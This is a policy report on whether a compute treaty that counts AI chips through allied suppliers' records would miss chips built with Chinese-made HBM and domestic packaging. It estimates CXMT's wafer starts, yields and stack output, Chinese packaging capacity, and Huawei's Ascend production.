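# Chinese HBM and chip packaging as an unmonitored source of AI chips under a compute treaty

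## Which AI chip production would a treaty that relies on allied suppliers not see?

A compute treaty is an international agreement that limits or monitors the computing power used for artificial intelligence. No state has signed one, but researchers have drafted several. The drafts all start from the fact that training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised processors, known as AI chips, which very few companies can make. A treaty body that counted the chips as they left the factory and tracked them to the data centre would know roughly how much computing power each country held.

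Most of those companies are in the United States or in places friendly to it. SK Hynix and Samsung make memory in South Korea, Micron is American, and TSMC makes processors in Taiwan. Much of the counting could therefore rely on these companies' records and plants, an arrangement this report calls the allied-vendor chokepoint. But China is building its own supply chain. CXMT and XMC make memory, firms such as JCET and Tongfu assemble chips, and Huawei designs the best-known Chinese AI processors, the Ascend line. A chip made through this domestic supply chain need not appear in any allied company's records.

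### What goes into an AI chip

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon (a die) or the finished package that holds several. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, describes the package in a September 2026 analysis of Huawei's chips. The logic die does the arithmetic. Beside it sits high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores data and moves it to and from the logic die very fast. Each HBM stack is a column of dies, usually 8 or 12 high, made of DRAM, a computer's ordinary working memory. Logic and memory both rest on an interposer, normally a passive slice of silicon with thousands of short, dense copper connections between them. Designers now put several logic dies in a package because a single die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks.

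"Packaging" refers to two separate jobs. In the first, the memory maker etches deep holes through the DRAM dies, fills them with metal, grinds and etches the back of the wafer until the metal shows, and joins the dies into a column. The result is an HBM stack, which one company can sell to another. The second job, advanced packaging, mounts the stacks and the logic dies side by side on an interposer to make one AI chip. TSMC calls its process for this CoWoS. The two jobs usually happen in different plants under different owners, so a treaty body can count production in two places. A country that wants to make AI chips on its own has to master both jobs.

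Memory also accounts for most of the component spending on the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Its share rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares*. Companies keep good track of parts that expensive, which makes the parts easier to audit later.

### A compute treaty in one draft

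*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, and want to stop the development of AI that far exceeds human ability until someone knows how to do it safely, so the limits they propose are strict. The United States and China would lead the treaty together through an Executive Council in which each holds a veto, and a technical body would coordinate the inspections.

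The draft's core rules restrict training runs, the long computations that produce AI models, according to their total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone may train freely below 10^22 FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a run of that size would be banned.

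Nobody can read a FLOP total off the outside of a building, so the draft limits hardware as well. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e: the peak arithmetic rate of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Scher and colleagues set this at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. They also express it in the measure that US export law uses, total processing performance:

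TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

The factor of 2 counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so an H100 comes to 989 × 16 = 15,824. Huawei's current Ascend 950 reaches about half of that. The unit doesn't measure memory speed, networking or software, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to fall further short of their data-sheet performance in real use than Nvidia's do.

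Any cluster larger than 16 H100e must be in a declared facility that is open to monitoring. This threshold follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100e would pass the prohibited level in about 28 hours.

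Article VI covers new chips. The technical body would track each one from fabrication until its installation in a declared facility, and the article names HBM, logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly as stages to follow. Production that can't be tracked would have to stop. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's stock. This matters a good deal for China, because it would justify strict tracking even in a country with a small share of the market.

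### How a count from suppliers' records would work

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise against relying on searches for data centres instead. Covert data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find facilities down to about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100e. Below that, a data centre starts to look like any other air-conditioned building. A cluster at this detection limit could break the treaty's main rule in little more than a day. They acknowledge that the estimate rests on a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

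The count from records would begin with memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would report how many HBM stacks of each type they sold, when, and to whom. Each chip design uses a fixed number of stacks, so the number of stacks sold limits how many chips can be made. For example, a packaging plant that receives 800,000 stacks for a processor that takes eight can make at most 100,000 processors. If the plant reports 96,000 good processors and 2,500 scrapped ones, then 12,000 stacks, enough for 1,500 processors, are missing, and someone has to explain where they went.

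After packaging, the chip's designer names its customers, and inspectors look for the chips, by serial number, in those customers' data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) lists the tools for this stage: a global registry of computing hardware, a chain of custody for each chip, and checks on who the buyer really is. The method is strong because inspectors can check each company's figures against those of the next company in the supply chain, so a packaging company that wanted to hide processors would have to persuade a memory maker to hide HBM stacks.

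American law already includes a small version of this kind of tracking. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought HBM under export control, with an exception for certain shipments. The exception bars sales to distributors and requires the seller to ship the HBM stacks directly to the packaging site. If the site's owner is headquartered in the US or a listed partner country, the site must confirm in writing that the packaged chips went to the named designer. Any other site must return the finished chips to the seller, who compares the number of stacks inside them with the number shipped. A discrepancy of more than 1 percent halts further shipments until the parties resolve it. If they cannot, the seller must report it within 60 days of finding it. The agency expected about ten such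 reports a year, which suggests it thought the counting was manageable.

The treaty body would need a legal way to obtain records even from allied suppliers. Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, whose political status would make it an awkward signatory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors through a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

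### The premise that few firms can do this

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They consider the second task technically solvable today because chip production is concentrated in a few companies. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM. TSMC dominates advanced packaging for frontier chips, with no rival of similar scale or yield. It also fabricates nearly all advanced logic, using extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. In the worst case, the treaty body could order these few plants to stop. Koopmanschap and Barten think production will probably stay concentrated in the coming years.

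They point out that if every new chip is monitored from the time it is made, the search for hidden hardware has to succeed only once, when the treaty begins. They do not dwell on the reverse, but any source of uncounted new chips would make the search permanent, and they rate the search as the task most likely to fail.

As a description of market share, the premise that allied suppliers make nearly all AI chips is mostly true. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips (880,000 H100e) and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips (23 million H100e), which puts Huawei's computing power at less than 4% of Nvidia's. But the claim that only three companies make HBM is no longer literally true, since CXMT and XMC have both started production. The next section examines how much they make. Market share also seems to be the wrong test for a treaty that counts chips,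 because the count would miss the output of any complete supply chain outside the allied firms, however small.

A treaty that relies on allied suppliers would not see AI chips made entirely or almost entirely in China. ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines does not prevent this production. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, prints Huawei's logic dies on older machines by exposing the same layer several times. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC at roughly the 5-nanometre class until the end of the decade, with about half the transistor density that TSMC offers at any given time. The resulting chips are weaker and cost more, but they still count toward a threshold of 16 H100 equivalents (H100e).

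In their notes on Article VI, Scher and colleagues list the same bottlenecks, with TSMC making around 90 percent of the most advanced logic and two or three companies dominating HBM, but they acknowledge that China has "an emerging domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips". They still call the monitoring of existing production quite feasible and do not take the point further. Their treaty does not rely on allied records alone, however, because China is a founding member and Article VI would apply to a memory plant in Hefei as much as to one in Korea. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside questions of sovereignty and say that they did not model how the US and China would check each other's enforcement. So neither paper claims that allied records can replace Chinese cooperation, though a reader could wrongly infer from the concentration argument that cooperation is optional.

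### Unmonitored production need not be secret

Koopmanschap and Barten consider only covert plants outside the regime. They argue that a hidden factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be too big and too complex. That seems right, but it doesn't apply to China's factories, which operate openly. CXMT, founded in 2016, is China's leading DRAM maker. SemiAnalysis' *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM* says the company is on its way to a listing on the STAR Market, Shanghai's exchange for technology firms. Huawei presented its chip roadmap at an engineering conference in 2026.

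A company's published accounts give revenue and perhaps capacity, but they do not normally count memory stacks by type and buyer, and no outsider has a right to enter and check. Koopmanschap and Barten report this kind of gap in Epoch AI's data on the owners of 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the chips to particular companies. It could attribute another 1.12 million to China, but not to a particular company there.

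Outside estimates are of limited help. Even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at no more than 6% of Nvidia's. That is useful for comparing the two companies, but if Nvidia's output is close to the median estimate, the difference between 4% and 6% is nearly half a million H100e. This margin is too wide for a treaty meant to track clusters of 16 H100e.

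Finding a hidden plant takes intelligence services. If a plant operates openly but its output is uncounted, the treaty's members would have to negotiate with China to have it declare the output and allow inspectors at the plant.

### What the December 2024 controls did to the records

An inspector could once have learned a fair amount about Chinese AI chips from allied suppliers' sales records. Chinese firms could buy HBM abroad, and they bought as much as they could before the rules changed. Epoch AI estimates that they bought more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. A treaty body with access to the memory makers' sales records for those years could calculate an upper limit on the number of chips built from that stock.

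The rule that ended this took effect on 2 December 2024, with compliance on HBM due by the end of the month. It requires a licence to send HBM to China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the rule covered all HBM stacks then in production, including those made outside the United States. It reaches foreign-made stacks through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign goods made with American technology, software or tools, so it also binds the Korean makers. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule by citing HBM's role in advanced AI, and listed military, cyber and surveillance uses as concerns.

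This is a licence requirement, not a flat ban. The exception described above allows some shipments if the finished chip stays below US performance thresholds and is not packaged at a Chinese facility that also produces advanced chips. But there is almost no legal way to export HBM for powerful Chinese-designed AI chips. This is a problem for a treaty, because allied sales of HBM for such chips should now be about zero whether Huawei makes ten thousand of them this year or a million. The controls hold down Chinese output, but they also remove the sales records an outsider could have used to measure it.

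Epoch AI's median breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production by memory source lets us work out what an inspector with full access to allied sales records would find for each source.

| Ascend chips, 2026 | Memory | Trace in allied sales records |
|---|---|---|
| 750,000 of the 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | None |
| 430,000 of the 910C | Samsung HBM stockpiled by the end of 2024, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | Old sales to China; for the smuggled part, sales to some other buyer |
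| 240,000 of the 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | None |
| 80,000 of the 950DT | Smuggled HBM | Sales to some other buyer |

Two thirds of the chips, 990,000 of 1.5 million, contain no known allied memory. Epoch AI says the exact mix is uncertain, and the type of memory in the 950PR is inferred from its specifications and a purported photograph. TSMC's records would add little because, although many of the logic dies in the 910C reportedly came from TSMC, the 950 series depends much more on SMIC.

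The 950PR, in the first row, would escape a count of HBM stacks even if China opened its memory plants to inspectors, because it seems to use something close to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones. Scher and colleagues propose to recognise AI chips partly by their large HBM capacity, and by that criterion half of Huawei's output this year would not be recognised as AI chips. The substitution leaves the 950PR with half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and Huawei aims it at the stage of running a model that needs bandwidth least. Its peak arithmetic rate, which is the basis for measuring chips in H100e, is the same as that of its HBM-equipped counterpart.

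Allied records can still help detect smuggling. A smuggled HBM stack left a Korean or American factory with an invoice naming its buyer, and if that buyer cannot show the finished chips, they will be missing from the count. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of its stockpile in 2026. After that, unless smuggling grows a great deal, nearly every new Ascend will belong in one of the rows marked "None".

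## How much HBM and advanced packaging can Chinese firms produce?

The published models imply that Chinese firms made between one and two million working HBM stacks in 2026, nearly all from CXMT's wafers. Recent press reports suggest the total was at the low end of that range or below it. Nobody has published a comparable total for packaging, but Chinese firms can probably package more AI chips than they can equip with Chinese-made HBM.

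These figures are uncertain. Company filings are the most reliable source, because listed firms face penalties for misstating their accounts. But the filings cover plant counts, revenue and investment plans, and hardly mention HBM. Estimates of HBM production therefore rely largely on analysts' models and press reports citing anonymous sources.

### CXMT's wafers

CXMT runs two DRAM plants in Hefei and one in Beijing. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) puts the capacity of each at around 100,000 wafers a month, or 300,000 in all. The number of plants comes from the company, but an earlier Tom's Hardware article attributed the 100,000 figure to unofficial reports. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) model a higher total of about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of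 2026, up from 265,000 a year earlier.

Nearly all of these wafers become ordinary memory. Wang and colleagues calculate from CXMT's listing documents that DDR and LPDDR, the standard memory in computers and phones, made up roughly 99% of its revenue in 2025. Revenue was about $8.6 billion, which leaves at most about $86 million for HBM. At $15 a gigabyte, which Epoch AI calls a very conservative price, that equals 240,000 stacks of 24 gigabytes or 360,000 stacks of 16 gigabytes. CXMT's HBM business was therefore small in 2025, regardless of press reports.

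CXMT's prospectus lists no HBM project either. The company planned to spend about 70% of the proceeds on production lines and DRAM technology and the rest on research. The omission is only weak evidence that CXMT has no HBM programme, since a company worried about American sanctions may prefer not to disclose one.

The main source for the split between HBM and everything else is the model by Wang and colleagues, which counts wafer starts, the number of wafers a plant begins to process each month. They estimate that CXMT was starting about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and they expect 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. They made these forecasts in June 2026, and for the later ones they assumed that the government will push CXMT towards HBM. CXMT would need that push because ordinary DRAM currently earns it higher margins and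 provides more than three times as many bits per wafer.

CXMT is also building new plants. Its Shanghai DRAM plant, which will include HBM lines, should receive its tools in the second half of 2026 and reach volume production in 2027. It is building another in Hefei, and funding talks are under way for a second Beijing plant. Unnamed sources told Reuters that these projects could together take CXMT past 600,000 wafers a month, according to The Standard's *CXMT plans second chip plant in Beijing*. Wang and colleagues expect it to reach 500,000 by the end of 2028.

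### From samples to limited production

HBM comes in generations (HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and now HBM4), each faster than the last. Claims about which generations CXMT can make have tended to be premature. In August 2024, the trade paper DigiTimes reported that CXMT was already mass-producing HBM2. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* repeated the report but cautioned that yields were unknown. A year later, SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reported that CXMT had not shipped much HBM.

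CXMT has since sent Huawei samples of HBM3 made on its 16-nanometre-class process. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to supply 8-high HBM3 steadily and might skip ahead to HBM3E because customers wanted something more competitive for 2027.

The best account of CXMT's HBM3E is a Reuters report of 28 October 2026, published by The Standard in Hong Kong as *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. It cites two people familiar with the plans. CXMT had sent several Chinese chip designers samples of a standard version and a version modified to improve yield, and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of the output was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. One of the two people said that in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. CXMT did not comment.

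The Information, a technology news site, first reported the story. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* relays its report that Alibaba's chip division T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon are testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027. Risk production is an early run before the process has fully qualified. Neil Shah of Counterpoint, a market research firm, called CXMT's HBM capability "unproven at scale" in Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. HBM3E cannot have added much to Chinese output in 2026, and any stacks CXMT made in quantity this year were older types.

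### Following a wafer to a working stack

In November 2026 Tom's Hardware wrote that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. In a model by Wang and colleagues, CXMT starts 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of that year, close to 9% of its capacity. The two claims can both be true, because wafer starts count the silicon that enters production, and most of it never reaches a customer.

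*How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria 2025) divides an HBM stack into three parts: the DRAM dies that hold the data, a base die that routes signals in and out, and the packaging that binds the dies together. Of the three, the DRAM dies compete with CXMT's ordinary products for production capacity, so an estimate of HBM output should start with them.

This example assumes that a 300-millimetre wafer holds 600 HBM dies, which is roughly right for dies of a little over 100 square millimetres. CXMT tests the dies before stacking them, and Wang and colleagues model a 35% pass rate, which leaves 210. A mature line making ordinary DRAM of the same generation would have a pass rate of 85% to 90%. Fewer HBM dies pass because they are larger, which makes each more likely to contain a defect, and because they must meet stricter performance requirements.

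The 210 good dies are enough for 26 stacks of eight. Stacking then causes its own losses, as thin dies crack or warp, joints fail and heat strains the column. Wang and colleagues model 70% of the stacks surviving, which leaves 18. The two yields multiply:

overall yield = 0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 0.25

About a quarter of the DRAM dies on the wafer therefore end up in a working stack. SK Hynix would get about 52 stacks from the same 600 dies if its reported 70% is an overall yield in the same sense.

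Taller stacks are harder to make because one bad layer ruins the whole stack. If 70% of 8-high stacks work and layers fail independently, each layer succeeds about 95.6% of the time, and only 58% of 12-high stacks would work (0.956^12 ≈ 0.58). A wafer with 210 good dies would then yield about ten working 12-high stacks. Real failures aren't fully independent, but yield still falls as stacks get taller, and Wang and colleagues also expect lower yields at 12-high.

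It isn't clear whether Reuters' yield of 20% to 30% refers to finished stacks or single dies, because Reuters defines yield as the share of chips coming off the line that meet specifications. If it refers to stacks after all losses, it is close to the 25% that Wang and colleagues model for HBM3, which is easier to make than HBM3E. If it refers to dies, and 70% of stacks then survive, the overall yield for HBM3E would be only 14% to 21%.

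The delay between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip also limits output in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that this takes five months and that SemiAnalysis's annual figures are the rates reached each December. An AI chip finished in November 2026 would therefore contain memory from a wafer started around June. If CXMT increased its HBM production evenly through the year, it was starting about 16,500 wafers a month in June, a little over half the December rate. Epoch AI calculates that the two timing assumptions together cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from domestic HBM by a factor of four.

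The same method gives a total of about two million stacks for 2026. Chips finished that year contain memory from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026, about 110,000 on this path, and each wafer would yield 18 stacks. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast the same number for 2026, but the agreement is weak evidence because both forecasts come from SemiAnalysis and the 600 dies are an assumption. Epoch AI's estimate is lower. It includes 240,000 Ascend 950DTs made with domestic memory, which carry four stacks each, or 960,000 stacks. Adding the stacks that go to other chip designers, and assuming that one package in five fails (Epoch AI's assumption for older Ascends), brings the total to about 1.5 million.

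Yield and delay explain much of the conflict between the two claims. "In volume" also has no fixed meaning, and a trade journalist could reasonably not apply it to a production line that wastes three of every four dies. But I doubt these explain all of the conflict. If CXMT was starting 16,500 HBM wafers in June, some 300,000 stacks a month should now be reaching the firms that assemble AI chips. That is hard to reconcile with the Reuters report that Chinese designers can't get enough advanced memory to raise output and that foreign HBM sells for several times its normal price through unofficial channels. The plant is probably behind the forecast.

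### What the Shanghai plant's "30,000 units" means

CXMT's largest known investment in stacking is a separate packaging plant in Shanghai. In June 2024 its parent company, Innotron, signed a contract for the land and committed at least 17.1 billion yuan ($2.4 billion), according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2024). Documents on a Shanghai government website, cited in the report, give the plant's capacity as 30,000 units a month and list through-silicon vias, the metal-filled holes that connect the layers of an HBM stack, among its technologies.

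Neither Bloomberg nor the later coverage in Tom's Hardware explains what a unit is. If a unit is a wafer, 30,000 units would become about 540,000 stacks at CXMT's modelled yields, 18 times as many as if a unit is a stack.

The figure of 30,000 a month seems much more likely to mean wafers than stacks. A plant that made 30,000 stacks a month would make 360,000 a year. At $15 a gigabyte, a 24-gigabyte stack sells for $360, so yearly sales would be about $130 million, and the plant would need 18 years of sales to match the cost of building it. Even at several times that price, the investment would look odd. A capacity of 30,000 wafers a month, however, equals the number of HBM wafers that Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to start each month by the end of 2026. This is still an inference, and a treaty body would want the original documents.

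The documents gave mid-2026 as the start of production at the plant, but in November Tom's Hardware still listed it as under construction and due by the end of the year. The plant can have contributed almost nothing to the stacks made in 2026, so CXMT must have used other lines or sent the stacking to partners.

### The other memory makers

Tom's Hardware goes through the remaining Chinese firms with a possible role in HBM. Most of the capacities below come from anonymous reporting.

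| Company | DRAM or HBM capacity, late 2026 | HBM status |
|---|---|---|
| XMC, Wuhan | HBM line of 3,000 wafers a month, under construction since early 2024 | No confirmed production |
| YMTC, Wuhan | About 5,000 wafers a month of phone-type DRAM, in testing | None apparent |
| Fujian Jinhua | 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month of older DDR4, about 90% of it for Huawei | Unproven |
| SwaySure, Shenzhen | 28-nanometre DRAM line, under construction | None apparent |
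| Huawei | No memory plant | Sells own-brand HBM, maker undisclosed |

Reuters reported on XMC's HBM line, citing unnamed sources and documents, according to TrendForce (2024). Epoch AI assumes that XMC is already increasing production and makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that XMC makes any. Even at full capacity and with CXMT's yields, the line would add only about 54,000 stacks a month. XMC's known business is flash memory, controllers and chip stacking for other firms, so it may have to get its DRAM dies from another company. If they came from CXMT, XMC would add stacking capacity but no DRAM.

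YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, could matter more later. It already bonds wafers together in mass production and has earmarked about half the output of its third Wuhan plant for DRAM. That plant should reach about 50,000 wafers a month by 2027. SwaySure reportedly has Huawei's backing, but the memory analyst Jim Handy doubts that its 28-nanometre line could make HBM.

Huawei announced in 2025 that it would offer "two proprietary HBMs". In March 2026 it launched the Atlas 350, a card built on the Ascend 950PR with 112 gigabytes of memory. Tom's Hardware describes this memory as HBM, though Epoch AI suspects it is LPDDR. Either way, another company must make the DRAM dies. CXMT is the obvious candidate, and Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to produce a custom HBM that departs from the industry standard. Adding Huawei's HBM to CXMT's would probably count the same stacks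 twice.

### Who does the stacking

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron stack their own HBM, but in China the work is spread across more firms. Patel and colleagues describe packaging houses such as JCET and Tongfu, which assemble and test chips for others, building the capacity to etch the vias in CXMT's wafers and stack the dies. They see this as a familiar pattern in China, where the state encourages several firms to develop the same capability and lets them compete. With the work divided this way, CXMT's wafers may pass through other companies' plants before they become finished stacks that can be counted.

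Tongfu has the best-documented role. It worked with CXMT on the HBM samples that Reuters reported in 2024, and Wang and colleagues believe the partnership has continued and its stacking has gradually improved. This information comes from unnamed sources and analysts. According to Tom's Hardware, Tongfu itself mentions only DRAM and flash packaging in its filings.

Large capacity figures for memory packaging may include little or no HBM stacking, because packaging ordinary memory mostly means putting finished dies into protective cases. TrendForce reports that the second phase of Tongfu's Tongke memory project will handle 150,000 wafers a month, several times the number of HBM wafers CXMT is thought to be starting, but the figure doesn't separate out any HBM stacking.

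Kaifa Technology told investors in September 2026 that its subsidiary Payton would build a research line for 3DS, the vertical stacking process used inside HBM, with a capacity of only 100 wafers a month. Tang, in *China's Kaifa Surges on USD273 Million AI Memory Chip Packaging Expansion Plan*, gives the completion date as December 2028. Payton is a leading DRAM packager, and Wang and colleagues place one of its plants (they spell it Peyton) next to CXMT's in Hefei. If a leading packager will still be at the research stage in two years, China may have fewer places able to stack HBM than its number of packaging firms suggests.

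### Who assembles the finished chips

The packaging houses have more experience with the later step of assembling AI chips on an interposer, known as 2.5D packaging. The firm to watch is SJ Semiconductor in Jiangyin, founded in 2014 by JCET and SMIC, which makes Huawei's logic dies. Huajin Securities' *盛合晶微（688820.SH） 新股覆盖研究* (2026), a broker's note on the company's stock market listing, credits it with mainland China's largest capacity for bumping 12-inch wafers, which means adding the tiny metal contacts that let dies connect to an interposer. Its revenue rose from 3.0 billion yuan in 2023 to 6.5 billion in 2025, and its profit rose from 34 million to 923 million. SJ Semiconductor may package Huawei's Ascend chips, but this is a guess based on SMIC's role in founding it.

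SJ Semiconductor's planned monthly capacity is 80,000 bumped wafers and 16,000 wafers of three-dimensional multi-chip packaging, according to *半导体材料跟踪点评*, a broker's note on packaging materials (Chen and Chen, 2025). Chen and Chen trace the figures to a social media account of the local development zone. These figures are for the completed projects and don't show how much capacity is already installed.

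Many other firms are expanding. TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026) reports nearly ten major projects announced between May and July 2026, worth close to 40 billion yuan. The table compares the most relevant plans with those of SJ Semiconductor, Payton and Tongfu.

| Firm and site | Planned work | Monthly volume | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
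| SJ Semiconductor, Jiangyin | Three-dimensional multi-chip packaging | 16,000 wafers | When complete |
| Payton (Kaifa) | 2.5D packaging | 10,000 wafers | December 2028 |
| JCET, Shanghai | Large multi-die packages for AI servers and GPUs | Not given | First phase, second half of 2028 |
| Tongfu, Tongda base | Multi-layer stacking, flip-chip, wafer-level and panel-level packaging | Not given | Fully running by April 2029 |
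| Union Semiconductor, Shanghai | Large multi-die packages for AI servers | Not given | Not given |
| Forehope, Ningbo | 2.5D among four kinds of line, for edge AI, cars and analogue chips | Not given | Built over eight years |
| Huatian, Nanjing | Packaging for memory controllers | Not given | Under way |

JCET's 7.8-billion-yuan plant is the one most directly aimed at AI chips. Yicai's *China's Biggest Chip Packaging Firm JCET Soars on USD1.2 Billion Expansion* (2026) links the company's 43% rise in first-quarter profit to demand from AI computing, so JCET already does some AI chip packaging. Huatian is also a large packaging company, but its Nanjing expansion doesn't include HBM stacking or interposers.

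These announcements help in estimating packaging capacity in 2028 and 2029, but not how many AI chips the firms can assemble today. If JCET, Tongfu or SJ Semiconductor publishes its installed capacity, the figure will be in an annual report or prospectus, and an outsider would still need to know how much of that capacity goes to AI chips. Huawei's capacity is even harder to estimate. Patel and colleagues believe the company wants to own its packaging as well as its logic and memory production, but they give no packaging volume.

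### Could packaging run out before memory?

Epoch AI assumes that HBM will limit Ascend production through 2028, and says its figures are upper bounds if packaging or logic runs short first.

The assumption looks safe for interposer assembly in 2026, because Huawei's suppliers have already handled more HBM than China now makes. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would make 653,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025, each with eight HBM stacks, mostly from stockpiles of foreign-made HBM. At that volume, packaging firms, presumably in China, mounted more than five million stacks that year. To supply stacks at the same rate, CXMT would need to start about 24,000 HBM wafers a month at the modelled yields. Wang and colleagues forecast that CXMT will pass that rate in the autumn of 2026, with the finished stacks arriving early in 2027.

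After that, assembly has to grow. A rough calculation shows by how much. The Ascend 950DT has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres and four HBM stacks. Allowing 120 square millimetres for each stack, plus some space around the parts, the interposer would be about 1,600 square millimetres, and roughly 25 would fit on a wafer. One interposer wafer then carries about 100 HBM stacks. With CXMT's yields held at today's modelled level, the need would be:

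| CXMT's HBM wafer starts a month | HBM stacks a month | Interposer wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (end of 2026) | 540,000 | 5,400 |
| 55,000 (end of 2027) | 990,000 | 9,900 |
| 100,000 (end of 2028) | 1,800,000 | 18,000 |

If SJ Semiconductor's 16,000 wafers of multi-chip packaging all went to interposer assembly, they would cover the need through 2027 but fall short by the end of 2028. Some of that capacity will surely go to other products, but JCET's and Payton's new lines should start to help in the second half of 2028. Packaging would run short sooner if CXMT's yields improved, because each of its wafers would then produce more stacks to mount. Huawei also plans bigger packages. Epoch AI points out that most of the fourfold gain Huawei promises between the Ascend 950 and the 970 must come from larger dies, more dies per package, or both, so each failed package would waste more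 good silicon. I consider Epoch AI's assumption sound for 2026, likely for 2027 and doubtful for 2028.

It is less certain, even now, that Chinese firms can stack HBM in quantity. The 910Cs of 2025 are no evidence that they can, because those chips used finished stacks from abroad. Wang and colleagues call die stacking the major obstacle for CXMT's HBM, but their own yields suggest that the DRAM dies are the bigger problem. If every stack worked, a wafer would give 26 usable stacks instead of 18. If 85% of the dies passed their test and the stacking yield stayed the same, it would give about 45. Better dies would only help if there were enough machines to stack them, and with the Shanghai plant late, a shortage of machines may have limited output more than die yield did in 2026.

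### Tools that China still imports

Most stacking equipment comes from abroad, but export controls cover it unevenly. According to Epoch AI, the machines that fill the vias with metal come from Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and are export-controlled. The controls also cover Lam Research's machines for etching the vias, but not Tokyo Electron's. Thinning tools from the Japanese firms DISCO and Tokyo Seimitsu face limited restrictions. SUSS MicroTec's and EV Group's temporary bonders, which hold a wafer steady during thinning, face no restrictions.

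The machines that press the dies together are a partial exception. Patel and colleagues say that Hanmi's HBM3 bonders, made in South Korea, are restricted, but they think older machines can do the work more slowly at little extra cost. They also report that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024. Chinese substitutes have started to appear. Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder, which joins copper pads directly without solder, in March 2026, and Hwatsing makes machines that polish the surfaces before bonding.

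## How many AI chips could China make without allied memory or packaging?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 240,000 AI chips in 2026 using HBM from Chinese plants, totaling about 121,000 H100e of computing power. Huawei will make another 750,000 with slower memory that probably also comes from CXMT. That brings the total without any known allied memory to almost a million chips, or about 500,000 H100e. Chinese firms presumably package all of them. Other Chinese designers add to these totals, but much less data has been published on them.

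### From memory wafers to finished chips

Epoch AI's model starts with memory because HBM is Huawei's scarcest component. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would have enough logic dies for more than five million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, but only enough HBM for about 300,000. With a shortage that large, the HBM supply almost entirely determines how many chips Huawei can make.

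The first input to Epoch AI's model is the number of HBM wafers CXMT starts, taken from forecasts by Wang and colleagues, plus a tenth for XMC. With the five-month delay described in the previous section, about 110,000 of CXMT's wafers go into 2026's chips. The model then applies yields to get the number of working stacks, allocates 75% of CXMT's stacks and all of XMC's to Huawei, and divides Huawei's total by four, the number of stacks in an Ascend 950DT.

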